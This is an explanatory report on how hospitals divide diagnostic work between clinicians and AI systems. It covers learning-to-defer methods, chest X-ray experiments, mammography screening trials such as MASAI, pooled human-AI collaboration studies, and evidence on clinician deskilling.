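Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and doctors keep ignoring the overlap. But in their model, the information available to an AI limits how strong it can become, so it may never pass the threshold in a task that depends on feeling a patient's abdomen. The model also assumes that the doctor gives the AI full weight, which the radiologists in the experiment did not do, and it leaves out the cost of the doctor's time. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a clinic, so a hospital cannot use the table to find its own case.

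The model is more useful for advising people who build or buy these systems. An improved version of an AI that uses the same kind of data will tend to have about the same overlap as the old one. To reduce the overlap, a developer has to give the AI information that doctors don't have, or train it to predict what they miss. A buyer who compares products only on accuracy could choose one that mostly finds what the radiologists already find.

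### Software that learns when to defer

The allocation rule needs an estimate of how well the clinician and the AI each perform at every AI score. A computer science method called learning to defer derives the allocation directly from past cases. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and credits Mozannar and Sontag with proving in 2020 that certain training methods lead to the best possible deferral policy.

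Simpler systems send a case to a clinician whenever the AI is unsure. But an unsure AI may still be better than the clinician, and a fairly confident one may be worse. Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred bedside films, on which the AI is wrong 20 times and radiologists 25 times, and 100 clear films of possible rib fractures, on which the AI is wrong 8 times and radiologists twice. If the hospital sends radiologists the films on which the AI is less reliable, they read the blurred ones:

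Errors = 25 + 8 = 33

A system that has learned where radiologists do better sends them the fracture films instead:

Errors = 20 + 2 = 22

There are a third fewer errors for the same number of readings. To learn a rule for assigning cases, the system needs clinicians' answers as well as the correct ones for its training cases. The rule is also specific to those clinicians. If the hospital's best fracture reader retires, the rule may go on sending fractures to people who are no better at reading them than the AI.

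*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a method that considers how uncertain each diagnosis is when deciding which patients to defer to experts. For fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a version that didn't use uncertainty. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition who are flagged.

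One clinical example is a system for staging liver fibrosis, or scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at early fibrosis. A decision model assigned each scan to one or the other. On test data, this reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by between 73.7% and 92.0%. The system's accuracy was 0.92 on internal data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets, on a measure that is similar to the AUC but is used for diseases with several stages. It was about as accurate as elastography, a test of liver stiffness.

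The liver study cites an earlier system, CoDoC, which uses the AI's confidence score to choose between the AI and a clinician. Both systems rely on clinicians and the AI having different strengths. When radiologists and the AI fail on the same cases, allocating cases between them helps little.

Most of these methods send each case to either the AI alone or the clinician alone. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option, a clinician who sees the AI's advice, which gives it the same three options as Agarwal and colleagues. Its method leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and trains separate software to sort the cases. That suits hospitals, which usually cannot alter the products they buy.

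Language models can also ask for more information instead of deciding a case or deferring to the clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested models on invented cases with missing evidence and scored the three responses separately. If an AI asks whether the patient has a fever, for example, the answer may allow it to decide, whereas deferring at once leaves the clinician with an incomplete case. The researchers did not count any deferral as correct, because there is no clinically validated standard for when an AI should defer. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a system that defers is being cautious or just unhelpful.

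### What clinicians do with the cases they get back

Such calculations assume that a clinician reads a deferred case as well as any other. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Jabbour and colleagues that casts doubt on this. In that research, clinicians told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the abstention to mean that the AI had found nothing alarming.

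If the AI reports all the plainly normal films, radiologists will soon realise that it could not clear any of the films they see, even if the department hides the message and just puts the films in their queue. They might start to expect disease and report more of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that allocation could change expectations in this way, but their calculation does not include the effect. A department could test for this effect by mixing some films that the AI would have cleared into the radiologists' queue without marking them.

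### When the clinician chooses what to hand over

In some clinics, the clinician will decide which cases go to the AI. A radiologist might let the AI report on all routine outpatient films without checking its reports, and read the intensive care films personally. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best AI for a clinician to delegate to in this way need not be the most accurate one.

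They start from the fact that people delegate by category. The radiologist can tell an outpatient from an intensive care patient but cannot tell which outpatient films the AI will get wrong, so the radiologist hands over either the whole category or none of it. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of outpatient and intensive care films and can choose between two AI systems.

| | Outpatient films correct | Intensive care films correct | Average |
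|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| AI system A | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| AI system B | 98% | 70% | 84% |

With either system, the radiologist leaves outpatient films to the AI and reads the intensive care films. The team is right on 92.5% of films with system A and 94% with system B, although B is much less accurate than A overall. B's poor results in intensive care don't reduce the team's accuracy as long as it isn't used there.

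That last condition matters in a hospital. A tired radiologist on a night shift might also hand over the intensive care films, which would make system B the more dangerous of the two. A department that buys a specialised system should have the software reject films outside its category.

Developers can build such a system gradually by seeing which cases people use their product for and retraining it for those cases. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that this often works well but does not always find the best design. Their proofs and simulations concern decisions in general, and they have not tested the results with doctors.

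### How far the radiology results apply to current AI

CheXpert dates from 2019, and a hospital buying software now would expect something better. A more accurate AI would probably take a larger share of the films. It might also read the clinical history, which would remove some of the radiologist's advantage. In Amin and colleagues' model, the history would make the AI stronger and increase its overlap with the radiologist, and both changes favour automation over assistance. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. A system that explains its reasons in words might help a radiologist see which evidence they have already counted.

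The calculation also covers only one finding at a time. For opacity alone, the AI could read about 49% of films without a radiologist. But if the AI's result is clear for the lungs and uncertain for the heart, the radiologist has to open the film anyway. If the AI could also read 49% of films alone for a second finding, and the two findings were unrelated, only 24% of films could go without a radiologist (0.49 × 0.49). A chest X-ray can show a dozen or more findings. The estimated time saving is therefore realistic when the referring doctor has asked a single question, but too optimistic for a general report.

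The AI's lead over radiologists depends partly on whose opinion counts as correct. Judged against the Mount Sinai experts, the AI beat 78% of participants. When the researchers replaced the experts with the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment, it beat only 43% to 48%. When they kept only the films on which the experts' answer was clear, it beat 61%. A standard built from participants' opinions may favour participants, so the 43% to 48% result is not necessarily closer to the truth. But a department that trusted a different standard might give the AI fewer films.

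The finding that AI assistance brings little benefit is more robust. Among radiologists without the clinical history, seeing the AI's output reduced the average error by about 3% under the most favourable of the researchers' standards and increased it by about 9% under the least favourable. There was no standard under which radiologists made the large gain that a more accurate adviser should bring.

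The radiologists knew they were reading old cases, and they filled in sliders instead of writing reports. This does not seem to have made them careless, since they were as accurate as the radiologists who had originally reported the same films, and a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Could training correct the errors?

If radiologists learned to combine the two opinions properly, AI assistance would be the best arrangement for many more films. The participants made the errors even though they had read about the AI's accuracy, studied 50 films with its predictions and passed a short test on how it worked, including the fact that it saw only the image. *OmniMed-Jev* also cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident AI output reduced clinicians' accuracy even after training in AI literacy.

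Neither result rules out the possibility that better training could help. To learn what an AI's prediction of 35% means on a film with an ambiguous shadow, a radiologist would need to see many such films, commit to an estimate each time, and then learn the correct answer. Reading about the AI's average accuracy does not teach this.

Practice changes how radiologists respond to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking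 it carefully. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two, and neither explanation would show whether radiologists had learned to allow for the overlap.

Changing the software may be easier than changing how radiologists behave. The program could ask for the radiologist's estimate first, then display a combined probability that allows for the overlap. In the example, it would show 22% instead of the AI's 35%. The formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 in the experiment shows that such a combination is possible with existing data. The software would have to be tested with radiologists who know it uses their estimates, because they might exaggerate them to move the result toward their own view.

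## Mammography screening, where the AI decides how many radiologists read

Breast screening programmes have tried case allocation on hundreds of thousands of women, so the evidence does not rely on calculations from old mammograms. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial in which an AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

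### Two readers and a consensus meeting

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. If either sees something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. Radiologists then decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

A second reader catches cancers that the first one misses. In the Danish screening records analysed in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, double reading raised sensitivity from the first reader's 63.7% to 73.9%. But almost all second readings are of healthy women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the first report from MASAI, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per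 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

### How the score sets the number of readers

The MASAI researchers used Transpara, commercial software that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its scale aims to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Results from the AI group among the first 80,000 women show why the second reader belongs there:

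| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 85% of the cancers were in the 7% of mammograms with the top score. If exactly a tenth of women get two readings and the rest get one, the saving is easy to calculate:

Average readings per woman = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

Reduction from double reading = (2 − 1.1) ÷ 2 = 45%

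*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual reduction of 44.2%, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other. This is close to the expected reduction partly by coincidence. Only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, which saved more work than planned, but the count also includes readings at consensus meetings, which were about as common in both groups and so made the percentage reduction smaller. Nobody measured the time saved, but at 50 mammograms an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, it would be about 970 hours.

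The AI also influenced how the radiologists read. They could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 to 10, the software could mark suspicious areas. The radiologists had instructions to finish their own reading before switching the marks on, and to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

### Results after two years of follow-up

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screening result and before the next round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and others grew afterwards, so better reading can catch only some of them earlier.

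Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the detection figures from Hernström and colleagues, and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
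| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1.9% (1.8–2.1) |
| False positives | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

Screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers and produced only seven more false positives, while nearly halving the radiologists' reading.

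The rise in sensitivity needs more care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other:

AI-supported reading = 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Double reading = 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 ÷ 431). Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from having fewer interval cancers.

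Screening can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have made the woman ill. The two groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers, but after two years doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would have become apparent later, others might never have, and some of the difference could be chance.

The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on whether AI-supported reading detects harmful cancers earlier or just detects more harmless ones. It did not find more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if the AI is finding cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in those women next time.

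### Non-inferiority and the 12% figure

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin researchers choose in advance. This design suits a method whose main advantage is something other than better results, such as less work.

The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading that the method would save. They would accept the method only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates stayed below 1.20.

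Ratio of interval cancer rates = 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88

95% confidence interval = 0.65 to 1.18

AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit is just under 1.20. It would have failed with an upper limit of 1.25, even if the ratio were still 0.88.

The widely reported 12% fall in interval cancers also comes from this ratio, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The absolute difference reported in The ASCO Post is equivalent to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

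The trial supports only the sensitivity claim in The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. It does not show that the AI lowers the interval cancer rate. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

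### Sorting the mammograms or marking them?

The AI group differed from the other group in at least four ways: most mammograms had one reader, radiologists saw a risk score, they could see marks on suspicious areas, and they had an instruction about the highest-risk cases. The trial tested these together, so it cannot show which of them helped radiologists find the extra cancers.

Sorting alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, because it mostly reduces the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. The score might help by changing what radiologists expect. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed it to radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and look harder at high-risk ones. The marks might help by pointing out small tumours that radiologists had overlooked.

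Despite the instruction, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software placed in the highest-risk 1%, so they were not simply obeying it. It is harder to tell whether the score made them less careful with low-risk mammograms, since a cancer missed there would appear only later, if at all.

A trial with four groups could separate the effect of sorting from that of marking: ordinary double reading, double reading with marks, sorting without marks, and sorting with marks. If most of the benefit comes from the marks, a programme with enough radiologists could keep both readers, show them the marks and perhaps find even more cancers.

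### Other ways to divide the reading

Three other large studies divided the work differently. In ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*), the AI replaced one of the two readers. In PRAIM (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), the AI labelled some mammograms normal and warned radiologists when they read a suspicious one as normal. In the Spanish trial AITIC (summarised in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*), the AI cleared low-risk mammograms by itself.

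| | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Germany | Spain |
| Women | 55,581 | 461,818 | 31,301 |
| Design | Every mammogram went through all the arrangements | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | Every mammogram went through both arrangements |
| Cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | 4.7 and 4.5 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Women recalled, with AI and without | 2.8% and 2.9% | 3.7% and 3.8%, after adjustment | 5.5% and 4.8% |
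| Reduction in readings | 50%, before consensus | None in the study; 57% in a model | 64% |

**ScreenTrustCAD.** Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of them flagged it, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's output in front of them. The researchers could then count what each combination of readers would have found:

| Readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
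|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. But radiologists still discussed every mammogram it flagged, and they knew whether their colleagues had flagged it too. The AI flagged 1,898 mammograms that no radiologist had flagged (the last row minus the first). The radiologists recalled 87 of the women with these mammograms, or 5%, compared with 40% when at least one radiologist had flagged the mammogram. Of the 87 women, 19 had cancer.

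Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the earlier readings made the AI's flags more likely to be dismissed in the discussion. If no radiologist had read the mammograms first, the discussion might have led to more recalls and more cancers found, so the figures for the AI alone may be too low for both.

Each woman went through every arrangement at once, so the design also cannot show which arrangement would lead to fewer interval cancers.

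In PRAIM, the AI labelled 57% of mammograms normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked. This arrangement is clinician-first because the warning came only after the radiologist's judgment. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

The study's weakness is that the two groups were not directly comparable. Some radiologists used the AI software for mammograms labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left fewer cancers to find in the AI group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported difference of one cancer per 1,000 depends on a statistical correction. The researchers tested that correction in several ways, and it held up. About 60% of the extra cancers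 were in situ, which again raises the question of overdiagnosis.

AITIC, a 2026 trial, used the same AI as MASAI but gave it a larger role. Under the AI arrangement, mammograms scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Two radiologists also read every mammogram in the ordinary way, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone.

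Recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the 5% margin for non-inferiority. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) incorrectly reports that the recall rate met the test. Using AI does not necessarily lead to more recalls. In Denmark, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% with AI-assisted double reading, while detection rose.

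### Before the last human reading goes

Reading low-risk mammograms takes a great deal of time for each cancer found. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms scored 1 to 7 for each cancer, or 100 hours of work at 50 an hour. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably want to spend those hours elsewhere. Three studies show how many cancers radiologists found among the mammograms that the AI considered low-risk:

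| Study | Low-risk mammograms | Cancers radiologists found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,000 women | 30,464 | 6 | 20 |
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 13 |
| AITIC | 19,917 | 11 | 55 |

Nine of the 11 cancers in AITIC were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. Based on the share of each type that the AI cleared, the rate was about 98 per 100,000 for tomosynthesis and 19 per 100,000 for ordinary mammograms, the latter being close to the MASAI figure. A programme should therefore not assume that a threshold that works for one type of image is safe for the other.

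These counts leave out cancers that the radiologists also missed. In MASAI and PRAIM, the radiologists knew when the AI had rated a mammogram low-risk, so they may have looked at it less closely. In PRAIM, they spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms the AI labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

The missing evidence is a randomised trial in which nobody reads the low-risk mammograms, with interval cancers as the main outcome. It would probably have to be bigger than MASAI. Accepting up to 20% more interval cancers may be reasonable when a radiologist still sees every image, but women might want a stricter limit when nobody does. The number of women needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks:

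Increase in size for a 10% margin = (ln 1.20 ÷ ln 1.10)² ≈ 3.7

That would mean about 370,000 women instead of 100,000, if interval cancers were as common as in Sweden and the two methods were equally good. The researchers would also need to follow the women through at least one more screening round to see whether the cancers the AI passed had grown or become more dangerous by the time someone found them.

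Some women would need a radiologist whatever score the AI gave. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists recalled 440 with scores of 1 to 9, and 114 of those recalls were for a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump. A score based only on the image cannot account for reported symptoms. The AI also failed to score 0.7% of the mammograms in its group, and ScreenTrustCAD excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated its software for them.

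The threshold must also suit the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, the threshold chosen from older images needed recalibrating. A badly set threshold can send women with cancer home if no radiologist reads their images, whereas it mostly wastes time if a radiologist reads every image.

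Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that MASAI "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial does support the smaller change from two readers to one for most women, which many Swedish regions have already begun to make, according to Lund University.

### Countries where one radiologist reads

In the United States and South Korea, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. MASAI's rule would save no work there, because giving 7% to 10% of women a second reading would raise the average from 1 reading per mammogram to between 1.07 and 1.10. Such a country could save readings only by leaving some mammograms unread by any radiologist, which is the step with the least evidence.

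Consensus discussions also protect women in double-reading programmes from the AI's false alarms. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and one radiologist flagged 4,972 mammograms, but radiologists dismissed more than two-thirds of them in consensus discussions. A radiologist working alone would have to dismiss the false alarms without consulting colleagues. Recalls in MASAI were also unusually low to begin with, at about 2%, and most of its radiologists read thousands of mammograms a year.

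AI may have more to offer where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reader to catch a missed cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's single-reading programme. With AI assistance, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. AI-STREAM is a better guide than MASAI for countries with single reading, and it supports having a radiologist read every mammogram with AI assistance.

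## Testing the division of work and watching it in use

AI-STREAM compared radiologists who had an AI's help with radiologists who did not. That shows whether the AI helps, but a hospital also needs to know how the AI would have done alone. If the AI makes fewer mistakes alone than with a radiologist, involving the radiologist lowers accuracy. The hospital may still have good reasons to involve one, such as the limits of the software's authorisation, but it should know how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

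### Six settings in which the AI alone scored highest

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, made both comparisons with 8,723 readings from two earlier studies. One was Rajpurkar's chest X-ray experiment. In the other, clinicians diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer. Clinicians and AI systems gave a probability for each case. The score, expressed out of 100, was:

Score = 100 × (1 − (p − y)²)

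The stated probability is *p*, and *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A clinician who gives a patient with melanoma an 80% chance of having it scores 96.0, and one who says 76% scores 94.2.

The table gives the difference in score between clinicians working with the AI and either clinicians or the AI alone, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

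| Setting | Readings | Compared with the clinician alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, readings weeks apart, no history | 1,980 | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) | −1.8 (−2.8 to −0.7) |
| The same, with the clinical history | 1,977 | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) |
| Chest X-ray, read alone and then with AI, no history | 875 | +1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | −2.5 (−4.2 to −0.7) |
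| The same, with the clinical history | 875 | +1.1 (−0.4 to 2.5) | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.1) |
| Melanoma, AI's advice | 1,508 | +8.4 (6.3 to 10.5) | −2.1 (−4.2 to 0.1) |
| Melanoma, AI's advice with explanations | 1,508 | +7.1 (5.0 to 9.2) | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.2) |

In every setting, clinicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but lower than the AI alone. The benefit to clinicians is clear in four settings, but could be zero in the two where radiologists also had the history. The AI's lead over assisted clinicians is clear in every setting except melanoma without explanations, where the interval just reaches zero.

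The six settings come from only two studies, so they are not six independent results. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, so part of their improvement may come from seeing the case again. The AI's lead is modest. On chest X-rays, it is about the difference between giving a patient who has the disease an 80% probability of having it and giving them 76%.

People and AI working together can do better than either alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming test in which an AI agent alone solved under 1% of the tasks, people alone solved 19%, and people with the agent solved 31%.

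### When people and AI do better together

Whether people or AI were stronger alone also mattered in a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much results vary within an experiment) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

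| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better party alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

One set of experiments in the analysis used AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either people or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

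Reading a scan is mostly a choice between set options, while drafting a report is closer to creating something. The results therefore favour sharing the drafting over sharing the reading, but only weakly, because the effect for creative tasks was estimated from 34 comparisons and could be zero. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because it is made against whichever party scored higher alone, and when the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly luck.

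Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

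A newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis could not establish this because only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance. The newer finding supports Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

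### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

The pair can make fewer mistakes of one kind than the AI alone, but more of the other. Suppose a hospital tests all three arrangements on 1,000 cases, 100 of them diseased.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 20 | 90 | 80% | 90% | 110 |
| AI alone | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 100 |
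| Clinician and AI together | 14 | 72 | 86% | 92% | 86 |

The pair beats the clinician on both kinds of mistake, and it makes the fewest mistakes overall. But it misses four more diseased patients than the AI does, in exchange for 18 fewer false alarms. If one miss is as bad as *m* false alarms, the pair is better than the AI when:

14m + 72 < 10m + 90

4m < 18

m < 4.5

The median radiologist in Rajpurkar's experiment treated a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the pair's mistakes total 100 and the AI's total 110, so the hospital should keep the pair. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the pair's total is 212 and the AI's is 190, so the AI alone is better. The hospital should choose *m* before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick the value that favours the arrangement it already has.

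The test should also include other thresholds for the AI. With a stricter threshold, the AI might miss 14 cases and raise only 65 false alarms. It would then do better than the clinician and AI together, however heavily misses were weighted against false alarms.

A hundred diseased cases are too few to settle the question. If the pair missed six cases that the AI caught, and caught two that the AI missed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

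### An AI for lung clots in daily use

Goldsmith-Pinkham followed a clot-detecting tool through everyday work at eight sites of an academic health system. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, with 62,915 of the scans taken after the AI arrived. For every 1,000 of those scans, the results were:

| | AI flagged a clot | AI found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported a clot | 89 | 16 |
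| Radiologist reported no clot | 17 | 878 |

The radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. This figure makes their agreement look stronger than it was, because two readers who each flagged a random tenth of the scans would still agree on 82%. On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its flags.

Neither experience nor time of day clearly affected how often radiologists rejected flags. Female radiologists rejected 12% of flags and male radiologists 18%. Radiologists who opened the AI's preview image for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who opened it for 8% or 45% of the alerts agreed with 81%. The 8% group may have been ignoring the tool, and the 45% group may have been checking it closely enough to find its mistakes.

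The tool was meant to move scans with suspected clots to the top of the queue. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of its alerts arrived after the scan was open. In practice it worked as a second opinion during the reading, which was not the division of work the hospitals had set up.

The study cannot show whether overriding the AI made diagnoses more or less accurate, because nobody independently established which patients had clots. Indirect evidence suggests little overall change. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and death rates stayed about the same.

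Some patients had another scan within 30 days. For 48 of them, only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan, and the radiologist and the AI both found none on 54% of the repeat scans. For another 26, only the AI had reported a clot the first time, and both found none on 65% of the repeat scans and a clot on 31%. These groups are small, and the repeat scans do not show who was right the first time, because treatment can dissolve a clot before the next scan.

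In a study reported by Respiratory Therapy, specialist chest radiologists reviewed the scans on which a clot-detecting AI and the original radiologist disagreed, and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. If the same rate held in the health system above, radiologists would be right in about 29 of the 33 disagreements per 1,000 scans, so letting the AI overrule them would do more harm than good. But the rate may differ there, and reviewing only the disagreements cannot find clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

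AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* describes a study in which using AI to sort CT scans for lung clots shortened patients' waits but did not improve radiologists' accuracy or reduce the number of clots they missed.

### Evidence that clinicians lose skill

A division of work that performs well at first may weaken the skills of the clinicians it depends on. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

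*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

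| | Before the AI arrived | After, on days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall in adenomas per examination could be due to chance. The rate for advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but they were too rare to rule out a modest fall.

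The main objection is that the researchers did not randomly assign which doctors used AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for the reason for each examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

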